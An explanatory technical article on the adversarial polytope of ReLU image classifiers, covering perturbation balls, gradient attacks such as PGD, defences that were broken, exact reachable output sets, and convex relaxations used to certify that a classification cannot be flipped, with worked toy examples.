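# The adversarial polytope and how it is used to decide whether a classification can be flipped

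## Classifiers, small perturbations and flipped decisions

The adversarial polytope of a neural network classifier is the set of all outputs the classifier can produce when its input changes within a stated limit. Researchers study this set to learn whether a small change to an input, often too faint for a person to see, can make the classifier choose a different class. Such a change usually exists for ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences since 2014, but most failed against more careful attacks. A proof avoids this problem for a given input by showing that every output in the set favours the same class, so no change within the limit can alter the decision.

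### A ReLU classifier, layer by layer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. When the input is an image, the classifier receives a long list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feedforward neural network passes that list through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write a network with k layers as

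ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, for i = 1, …, k−1

zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0), for i = 2, …, k−1

starting from z₁ = x. The first line is a weighted sum. Each entry of ẑᵢ₊₁ adds up the numbers in zᵢ, multiplied by weights from the matrix Wᵢ, and then adds a constant from bᵢ. The second line applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") to every entry separately, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a middle layer is a hidden neuron. The neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise.

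Training sets the weights and constants. After that, the network is a fixed but awkward function of its input x. Its output changes linearly with x as long as no neuron switches on or off. When a neuron switches, a different linear formula applies, and a network with thousands of neurons can have a huge number of these formulas.

The last layer has no ReLU. Its output, f(x) = ẑₖ, contains one score per class, called a logit, and f_j(x) is the logit of class j. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most software then applies the softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. People read these results as the network's confidence in each class. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the prediction.

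The discussion below uses a toy network with one input x, one hidden neuron that computes h = max(0, 20x − 18), and two classes, A and B, with logits f_A = 1 and f_B = h. At x = 0 the neuron is off, so the logits are 1 and 0 and the network predicts A. At x = 1 the neuron outputs 2, so the network predicts B.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two logits are equal. In the toy network it is the single point x = 0.95, but in the space of images it is a surface with a complicated shape. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, computed individual points on this surface for a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. Given an image, they looked for the nearest input where two classes tie for the highest softmax score. The boundary was far from flat. When they estimated the distance to it by extending the network's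 local slope in a straight line, the estimate was too small, in some cases by a factor of 20 or more. Their network used a smooth function in place of the ReLU. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, but with enough pieces a straight-line estimate can be just as inaccurate.

### The perturbation ball and adversarial examples

To ask whether a small change can flip a decision, one has to fix what counts as small. The usual choice is a number ε and the rule that no coordinate of the input may move by more than ε. The inputs that obey the rule form the perturbation ball:

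B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

This is the ball of the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. The ball is a cube. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists two other common measures, Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0). Each gives a ball of a different shape, and an answer for one shape doesn't necessarily hold for another. For images, the changed pixel values must also stay in the valid range from 0 to 1.

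An adversarial example is an input inside the ball around a correctly classified x that the classifier assigns to a different class. The term dates from around 2014, when researchers noticed how small a change could flip a deep network's decision. Serban and colleagues trace the underlying technique to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails.

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the altered picture looks the same as the original to a human eye. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3%.

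Goodfellow and colleagues explain that many small changes to a classifier's inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum over n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and 150,000 inputs, roughly a small colour photograph, the rise is about 1,050 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about half the changes lower the sum. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail when the same amount of change is chosen deliberately.

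### Searching the ball

To find the right change, an attacker picks a loss function L that grows as the classifier gets the answer more wrong. This is typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax score of the correct class y. The attacker then computes the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed all pixels by ε in those directions in a single step. A single step takes little compute, but later work showed that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts.

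Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball, runs tens or hundreds of steps, and repeats from new random points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark.

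Anyone can confirm a flip that PGD finds by feeding the input to the network, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no flip exists. In the toy network with x = 0 and ε = 1, the ball runs from −1 to 1, and every input from 0.95 upwards is at or past the boundary. But below 0.9 the hidden neuron is off and the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never moves from where it started. Only a start in the top twentieth of the ball leads to the flip, so ten random starts will all miss it about 60% of the time.

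Attacks on real networks can also miss perturbations that flip the decision. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. PGD, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts with ε = 0.1, failed to change a small network's correct classification of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

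PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If the softmax score of the correct class is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and floating-point arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model whose gradient was rounded to zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD useless against it. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's weakness.

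Mądry and colleagues had a serious argument for trusting PGD anyway. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't cover every point in the ball, and they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

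### Defences that did not last

Researchers began to ask for proofs mainly because defences proposed from 2016 to 2018 were repeatedly broken. A typical paper proposed a change to the network or its training and reported that most known attacks now failed. In 2017, new attacks broke defensive distillation, a 2016 method that retrains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. Methods for detecting adversarial examples also performed poorly that year.

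*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None came with a proof, but all claimed to hold even against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient. Some inserted a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some made the computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. These seven defences kept PGD from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them.

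The remedies were simple. Where a defence cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable filter, for example, Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged, since its output was close to its input. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Used alone, four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and two more fell to 5% and 9%.

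The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients. It trains the network to correctly classify the perturbed inputs that PGD produces. At ε = 0.031, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, but nobody had shown that a better attack would not reduce that accuracy.

Better testing helped less than one might have hoped. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed specifically for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got around every one using only existing tools (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Croce and Hein ran an automated set of four attacks on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models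 the drop exceeded 10%.

The underlying problem, according to Athalye and colleagues, is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Running more attacks cannot show this. Wong and Kolter concluded that classifiers should come with a guarantee, which led them to certified training, which means training a network so that such guarantees can be found.

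### The question in one formula

Let y be the class the network predicts for x. For any rival class j, the margin at an input x′ is f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), the lead of y over j. A flip to j needs a margin of zero or less. The question for everything that follows is therefore whether

min { f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) : x′ ∈ B_ε(x) } > 0 for every class j ≠ y.

If so, the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball, though it is still wrong if y is not the true label. A classifier of handwritten digits has nine rival classes to check for each image, so answering the question takes nine separate minimisations.

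An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the true minimum can't be higher than the margin of any input the attack tries. In the toy network, when PGD gets stuck below 0.9, it finds a margin of 1, but the true minimum is −1, at x = 1. A proof needs a lower bound above zero, a number that the margin doesn't fall below anywhere in the ball. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs, and a certificate is a proof that every margin stays positive over the whole ball.

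A verifier is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains a flip. Wong and Kolter describe their test as having "zero false negatives", meaning that it may flag a harmless input but flags every adversarial example.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case by finding either a certificate or a flip. Even a complete verifier will leave some cases open if it has a time limit, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out.

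An incomplete verifier may return "undecided" no matter how long it runs. The ball may then contain an input that flips the classification, or it may contain none but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it.

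## The exact set of reachable outputs

The margin between two classes depends on an input only through the logits. To find the smallest margin over the perturbation ball, one can therefore gather all the logit vectors that the network produces on the ball and look for the smallest margin among them. Wong and Kolter, who posted their paper in 2017 and published it in 2018, named this collection the adversarial polytope:

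Z_ε(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here Δ is the list of changes to the coordinates of x, and ‖Δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. Each allowed Δ gives one point in the set, with one coordinate per class. With two classes the set is a shape in the plane, and with ten it lies in ten-dimensional space.

For the toy network from the previous section, with x = 0 and ε = 1, the logit of A stays at 1 and the logit of B takes every value from 0 to 2, so the adversarial polytope is the vertical segment from (1, 0) to (1, 2). An output belongs to this set even if very few inputs produce it, so the set includes the flips that PGD is likely to miss.

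The perturbation ball and the adversarial polytope lie in different spaces. The ball is a set of inputs, and it is a cube regardless of the network. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a digit, it has 784 dimensions. The adversarial polytope is a set of logit vectors with one logit per digit, so it has at most ten dimensions, and its shape depends on the network's weights. Many inputs can produce the same logits, so a point in the polytope shows that some input in the ball produces those logits but doesn't identify which one.

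A ReLU network is continuous, so its logits never jump when the input changes smoothly. Because the ball is closed, bounded and in one piece, continuity ensures that the adversarial polytope is too. Some point of the polytope therefore attains the smallest margin, and if the polytope has points on both sides of a decision boundary, it also has a point on the boundary.

Engineers often call the same object an output reachable set. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines it for any set of inputs, and the adversarial polytope is the case where that set is a perturbation ball. In control theory, though, a reachable set usually means the states that a physical system can get into over time, and the network may be one component of that system. In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers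 via output range analysis* (2020), for example, the network receives the system's state and outputs a control command, which changes the state the network receives next. A classifier's logits don't feed back into its input, so the analysis only has to cover one pass through the network.

### One convex piece for each on/off pattern

A ReLU network follows a single linear formula until one of its neurons switches on or off, and this determines the structure of Z_ε(x). A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat surface. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a polytope as an intersection of half-spaces. Every polytope is convex under this definition, although some writers use "polytope" more loosely.

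Suppose someone decides for every hidden neuron whether it is on or off. Such a choice is an activation pattern, and a network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ of them. The inputs in the ball that produce a given pattern form a polytope, for the following reason:

1. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The condition that it is on, or that it is off, is one linear inequality, which the inputs in one half-space satisfy.
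2. Once the pattern of the first layer is fixed, each of its neurons outputs either zero or its weighted sum. The numbers that reach the second layer are then linear formulas in x as well, so each second-layer neuron adds another linear inequality. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.
3. The ball is itself the solution of linear inequalities, two for each coordinate.

Call this polytope P_s for the pattern s. It may be empty, because the inequalities of many patterns contradict each other. Where it is not empty, the whole network reduces to one formula, f(x′) = C_s x′ + d_s, with a fixed matrix C_s and a fixed vector d_s. A linear formula sends straight segments to straight segments, so the outputs from P_s form a convex polytope in logit space. Every input in the ball has some pattern, which gives

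Z_ε(x) = the union over all patterns s of { C_s x′ + d_s : x′ ∈ P_s }.

The adversarial polytope usually isn't a polytope in the sense of Liu and colleagues, which requires convexity, because a union of convex pieces need not be convex. Wong and Kolter introduce the name in quotation marks and say that the set is non-convex for networks with several layers. If the ball is so small that no neuron can switch on or off, there is only one piece, so the set is convex. With two inputs and two logits, that piece is a parallelogram, possibly flattened to a line segment or a point.

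Wong and Kolter also plotted the set for random networks with two inputs, two logits and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, by feeding in a dense grid of inputs. In one network with ε = 0.05, the first logit ranged only from 1.81 to 1.85 and the second from −1.33 to −1.29. This works for two inputs, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Xiang and colleagues computed the pieces one layer at a time. A ReLU layer leaves a point unchanged if all its coordinates are positive and sends it to the origin if none are. If some coordinates are positive and others negative, the layer sets the negative ones to zero, which flattens that part of the set onto a coordinate axis or plane. A layer with n neurons can therefore split each piece it receives into up to 2ⁿ pieces.

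Xiang and colleagues tried this on a network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, with random weights. The 49 hidden neurons have 2⁴⁹ possible on/off patterns, about 563 trillion. For inputs in the ball of radius 1 around the origin, the exact output set had only 1,250 pieces, up from 20 after the first layer. Finding them took about 21 minutes on a personal computer. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 inputs from a regular grid, and all the outputs fell inside the computed set.

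The small count is typical. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved an upper bound on the average number of patterns in networks with random weights. For N neurons and n inputs, the average is at most roughly Nⁿ/n!, however many layers the network has. With 49 neurons and three inputs this is about 19,600, which is consistent with 1,250 pieces inside one cube. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the patterns on a plane through input space. The count stayed close to its starting value of about N²/2. The bound is far larger for images because the number of inputs is the exponent. For 784 pixels and 5,000 neurons, it has more than 900 digits.

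Each pattern gives one polytope P_s in input space and one piece of the adversarial polytope in logit space, so the two are easy to confuse. Research on the geometry of ReLU networks mostly concerns the polytopes in input space. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses the fact that each pattern picks out one polytope of input space on which the network is linear. This division of input space depends only on the network, not on a particular image or ε. Its regions fit together without overlapping, while the pieces in logit space may overlap or coincide.

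Hanin and Rolnick call a region with a single on/off pattern an activation region, and prove that activation regions are always convex. A linear region is a connected area where the network's slope stays the same, and it can be non-convex. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats the two as identical, on the grounds that neighbouring activation regions have the same slope only for exceptional weights. This simplification is reasonable, but Hanin and Rolnick point out a fairly common exception, in which a whole layer is off and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

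### A triangle with two spikes

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to produce a non-convex set. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the map

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

for inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, which is the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the last layer passes u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, they are the logits, and the set U of all pairs (u₁, u₂) is the adversarial polytope.

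Before the ReLU, the map is linear. It turns the input square into a tilted rectangle with corners (−3, 0), (0, −3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The ReLU then treats different parts of the rectangle differently:

- The part where both coordinates are positive stays where it is. This is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Where only the first coordinate is positive, the ReLU moves each point straight up to the horizontal axis. The corner (2, −1) lands on (2, 0), so these points cover the axis from 0 to 2.
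- Where only the second coordinate is positive, the points move sideways to the vertical axis and cover it from 0 to 2.
- Where neither coordinate is positive, every point goes to (0, 0).

So U is a triangle with two spikes, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the other from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The tips (2, 0) and (0, 2) both belong to U, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1), does not. Both neurons would have to be on to produce (1, 1), and then u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1. That sum is at most 1 for inputs in the ball, but the coordinates of (1, 1) sum to 2.

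The left edge of the input square shows how the gap arises. As x₂ rises from −1 to 1 with x₁ held at −1, the output starts at the tip (2, 0) and moves inwards along the spike to (1, 0). There the second neuron switches on, and the output moves along the long side of the triangle to (0, 1). Then the first neuron switches off, and the output moves out along the other spike to (0, 2). The straight path through the inputs becomes an output path with two bends, which goes around (1, 1) instead of through it.

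### The flip question in output space

The decision boundary is a complicated surface in input space, but in logit space the boundary between classes y and j is the flat surface where z_y = z_j, which is the same for every network. All the complexity is in the shape of Z_ε(x).

The network predicts y, with no tie, exactly when its logits lie in the safe set

{ z : z_y > z_j for every class j ≠ y }.

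Each condition describes a half-space, so the safe set for a ten-class digit classifier is the intersection of nine half-spaces, which is convex. Liu and colleagues state the robustness question as whether the reachable set lies entirely inside this safe set. If any part lies outside, the classification can change.

For a single rival j, let c be the vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The margin of a logit vector z is then c·z, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is just z_y − z_j. The minimisation at the end of the previous section becomes

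min { c·z : z ∈ Z_ε(x) }.

A flip to j is possible exactly when this minimum is zero or less, that is, when the set touches or crosses the boundary z_y = z_j. The computation can be pictured as sliding a flat sheet, parallel to the boundary, towards the set from far away on j's side. The minimum is the margin at the point where the sheet first touches the set.

At a point where j overtakes y, a third class may have a higher logit than both. The prediction has still changed, and the set also crosses the boundary between y and the third class, so testing each class separately catches every flip. Wong and Kolter's formal guarantee allows ties, where the smallest margin is exactly zero, but here a tie counts as a flip.

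A verifier with the exact set of reachable outputs never has to return "undecided". If the reachable set lies inside the safe set, the classification is certified, and if any point lies outside, some input in the ball produces it. Xiang and colleagues' method has this property because it computes the exact set.

### Replacing the set with its convex hull

Minimising a margin over a union of many pieces means minimising it over each piece. Minimising a linear margin over a single convex polytope, given by a manageable list of inequalities, is much easier because it is a linear program: a linear function is minimised subject to linear inequalities, which standard software does quickly. Replacing the exact set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, does not change the minimum of a linear margin.

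The convex hull of a set S, written conv(S), is the smallest convex set that contains S. In the plane it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around S. It consists of all the weighted averages

z = γ₁z₁ + … + γₙzₙ

of points z₁, …, zₙ in S, where the weights γᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1.

**Lemma.** A linear margin c·z has the same minimum over Z_ε(x) and over its convex hull.

*Proof.* Let μ be the minimum over Z_ε(x). The hull contains Z_ε(x), so the minimum over the hull can't be higher than μ. Now take any point z of the hull and write it as a weighted average of points zᵢ in Z_ε(x). Because the margin is linear,

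c·z = γ₁(c·z₁) + … + γₙ(c·zₙ) ≥ γ₁μ + … + γₙμ = μ.

So no point of the hull has a margin below μ, and the two minima are equal. ∎

This is a general fact about linear functions. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (2022), a paper on setting transaction fees in blockchains, proves the version for maxima and notes that the two sets of best points may differ even though the best values agree. For example, the largest value of u₁ + u₂ on U is 2, and only the tips (2, 0) and (0, 2) reach it. The hull of U is the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every point on the side between the tips reaches 2, including the impossible output (1, 1). In general, the hull gives the right minimum, but a point that attains it may not be an output of the network. The corners of the hull are always outputs, and at least one of them attains the minimum.

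The same conclusion holds for all rivals together. The safe set is convex, so if it contains the adversarial polytope, it also contains the polytope's convex hull. The hull is therefore enough to decide exactly whether a flip exists, even though the network can't produce three quarters of the hull of U, by area.

The lemma depends on the margin being linear, so it applies to the logits and not to the hidden layers. In an example from Mao and colleagues, U is the output of a hidden layer, and further layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This sum is at least 1 everywhere on U but falls to 0 on the hull, at the point (1, 1). A verifier that replaced U with its hull before analyzing the remaining layers would therefore get a lower bound that is too low by 1.

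Finding the convex hull of the final outputs is in general as hard as deciding whether the classification can be flipped. Practical methods therefore use larger convex sets that are easier to describe.

The lemma also explains how the convex polytope attack works, though this attack, despite its confusingly similar name, does not concern the set of outputs reachable from a perturbed input. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) presents it as a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data rather than the input to be misclassified. The attacker slightly changes a few training images, which keep their correct label, and aims to make the trained classifier give that label to a chosen target image. The polytope is the convex hull of the altered images' feature vectors, the numbers that a network computes for each image before its final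 linear layer. If a linear classifier gives every altered image the same label, its margin for that label is positive at all of their feature vectors and therefore throughout their hull, so a target whose feature vector lies in the hull gets the same label. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) improved the attack by pushing the target towards the centre of the hull, which raised the success rate by about 50% against some networks.

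### A running example

The following network is small enough to solve by hand, and later sections return to it to compare the exact set with larger convex sets. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f_A = 1 − h₂, f_B = h₁

The nominal (unperturbed) input is (0, 0). Both neurons output zero there, the logits are (1, 0), and the network predicts A. The perturbation ball is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε. The neurons switch on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, which are the square's diagonals. They cut the square into four triangles, one for each activation pattern.

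| Part of the square | h₁ | h₂ | Logits (f_A, f_B) | Piece of the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | (1 − x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | The triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 2ε) and (1 − 2ε, 0) |
| Top | on | off | (1, x₁ + x₂) | The side from (1, 0) to (1, 2ε) |
| Bottom | off | on | (1 − x₁ + x₂, 0) | The side from (1, 0) to (1 − 2ε, 0) |
| Left | off | off | (1, 0) | The corner (1, 0) |

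The right-hand part of the square produces the whole triangle, and the other three parts produce only points in it. The adversarial polytope is therefore the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 2ε) and (1 − 2ε, 0).

This set is convex even though both neurons switch inside the ball, because the pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) that reach the ReLU form a diamond centred on the origin with its corners on the axes. When the ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, the points land on parts of the axes that the diamond already covers. In Mao and colleagues' example, by contrast, the rectangle extends further to the right below the horizontal axis than on or above it, and the ReLU flattens this overhang into a spike.

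The margin of A over B is f_A − f_B = 1 − h₁ − h₂. On the triangle it is smallest along the side from (1 − 2ε, 0) to (1, 2ε), where it equals 1 − 2ε everywhere. This side is parallel to the decision boundary f_A = f_B, so as ε grows, the whole side reaches the boundary at once, when ε = 0.5.

With ε = 0.4, for example, the corners are (1, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0), and the smallest margin is 0.2, so no change of 0.4 or less per coordinate can flip the decision. With ε = 0.6, the smallest margin is −0.2, at the input (0.6, 0). Both neurons output 0.6 there, so the logits are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and the network predicts B.

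In input space the same boundary has bends. Its middle part is the vertical segment from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5). Above this segment the boundary slants left along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and below it the boundary slants left along the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. At ε = 0.5 the right edge of the square coincides with the vertical segment.

The exact set is convex, so it equals its convex hull, and checking it proves that prediction A is safe for every ε below 0.5. If a verifier that uses a larger set returns "undecided" for such an ε, the only reason is the extra points in that set.

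## The convex outer polytope and what it can prove

The convex hull of the adversarial polytope is too hard to compute, so Wong and Kolter enclose the polytope in a larger convex set that is easy to write down, the outer polytope Z̃_ε(x). This set contains every logit vector the network can produce on the perturbation ball, and also some it can't. If the outer polytope lies in the safe set, so does the adversarial polytope inside it, and no allowed change can flip the classification.

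Finding the smallest margin on this set is a linear program if linear equations and inequalities describe the set. Linear inequalities describe the perturbation ball exactly because it is a cube. (A Euclidean ball is round, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates.) The weighted sums in each layer, known as affine layers, are linear equations, so only the ReLUs still need a linear description.

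### Three ways to enclose a ReLU

Take one hidden neuron with input a and output z = max(0, a), and suppose a verifier has proved that a stays between l and u for every input in the ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, distinguish three cases. In two of them, the neuron is stable and a linear equation describes it exactly. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and z = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0.

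If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The graph of its output against its input is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Any convex set that contains this bent line must also contain points off it, so some error is unavoidable. The common enclosures differ in how many extra points they include.

The simplest relaxation is the box, 0 ≤ z ≤ u, which puts the same limits on z whatever the neuron's input. Interval bound propagation (IBP) treats a whole network this way. Gowal and colleagues store each layer's intervals as a list of centres μ and a list of half-widths r. An affine layer turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

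The box takes little computation because it ignores every relation between neurons, but this also makes it inexact, even on affine layers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of a network that adds x and −x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the box relaxation gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. Such errors grow with depth. In Wong and Kolter's random network, the first logit stays between 1.81 and 1.85, but intervals computed layer by layer gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

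Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by computing the margin directly from the last hidden layer instead of from separate intervals for the logits. Suppose the logits are f_A = 1 + h and f_B = h, with h between 0 and 2. Their intervals are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, which give a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives the true margin, 1.

A second enclosure is a strip between two parallel lines:

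ua/(u−l) ≤ z ≤ u(a−l)/(u−l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent line, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Weng and colleagues use the strip between these lines, and Wong and Kolter in effect use it too when they replace the linear program with a faster bound, as *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains.

The strip suits verifiers that work with zonotopes, which are convex shapes whose opposite faces are parallel. These verifiers write each value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared variables e₁, e₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example above, x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and −x becomes −0.5 − 0.5e₁, so the sum is exactly 0. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier scales the input's formula by u/(u−l), shifts it to the middle of the strip and adds one new variable for the unknown position within the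 strip. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still handles ReLUs this way.

The triangle relaxation uses three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a−l)/(u−l)

The ReLU relaxation is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers introduced it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), using it inside a complete verifier to rule out large groups of on/off patterns. Later papers often credit it to Wong and Kolter, who cite Ehlers for it. Their contribution was to build a verifier and a training method on the relaxation alone.

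The triangle is the convex hull of the bent line, so no convex enclosure of a single ReLU can be tighter. With l = −1 and u = 1, the box has area 2, the strip 1 and the triangle 0.5. The box and the strip both contain the triangle, but neither the box nor the strip contains the other. The strip includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces, and the box includes the corner (−1, 1), which pairs the lowest input with the highest output.

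Many current verifiers keep the triangle's upper line but use a single lower line, z ≥ αa, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes this version. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the triangle's two lower sides, and setting it to u/(u−l) gives the strip. With only two lines per neuron, a verifier can pass bounds from layer to layer without a general linear programming solver, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026).

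### The linear program

With the triangle relaxation in place, the whole problem can be written out. In the layer notation from the first section, neuron j of layer i has input ẑᵢⱼ and output zᵢⱼ, with pre-activation bounds lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ. With the vector c defined as before, the program is to minimise the margin

c·ẑₖ

subject to the limits on the input,

xⱼ − ε ≤ z₁ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + ε, for every coordinate j,

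the affine layers,

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, for i = 1, …, k−1,

and one of the following for each hidden neuron:

- zᵢⱼ = ẑᵢⱼ, if lᵢⱼ ≥ 0
- zᵢⱼ = 0, if uᵢⱼ ≤ 0
- zᵢⱼ ≥ 0, zᵢⱼ ≥ ẑᵢⱼ and (uᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ(ẑᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ), if lᵢⱼ < 0 < uᵢⱼ

The variables are the inputs, the logits, and the input and output of every hidden neuron. The constraints describe a polytope in a space with one dimension per variable. The outer polytope Z̃_ε(x) is the projection of this polytope onto logit space, so a logit vector belongs to it if some choice of the other variables satisfies all the constraints. The projection of a convex polytope is also a convex polytope.

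Each rival class needs its own program, and the programs differ only in c. Wong and Kolter judged standard software too slow to solve them all, and the next section explains their shortcut.

### The running example, enclosed

For the network with hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), both neurons receive inputs between −2ε and 2ε. Write a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the triangle's upper line becomes a/2 + ε, and the program is to minimise 1 − h₁ − h₂ subject to

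−ε ≤ x₁ ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x₂ ≤ ε

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ a₁, h₁ ≤ a₁/2 + ε

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ a₂, h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + ε

This one doesn't need a solver. Adding the two upper limits gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε,

so the margin is at least 1 − 3ε. It reaches that value at x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0, with both hidden outputs at 1.5ε. The full outer polytope is the pentagon with corners (1, 0), (1, 2ε), (1 − ε, 2ε), (1 − 2ε, ε) and (1 − 2ε, 0). The exact set, a triangle, has three of these corners.

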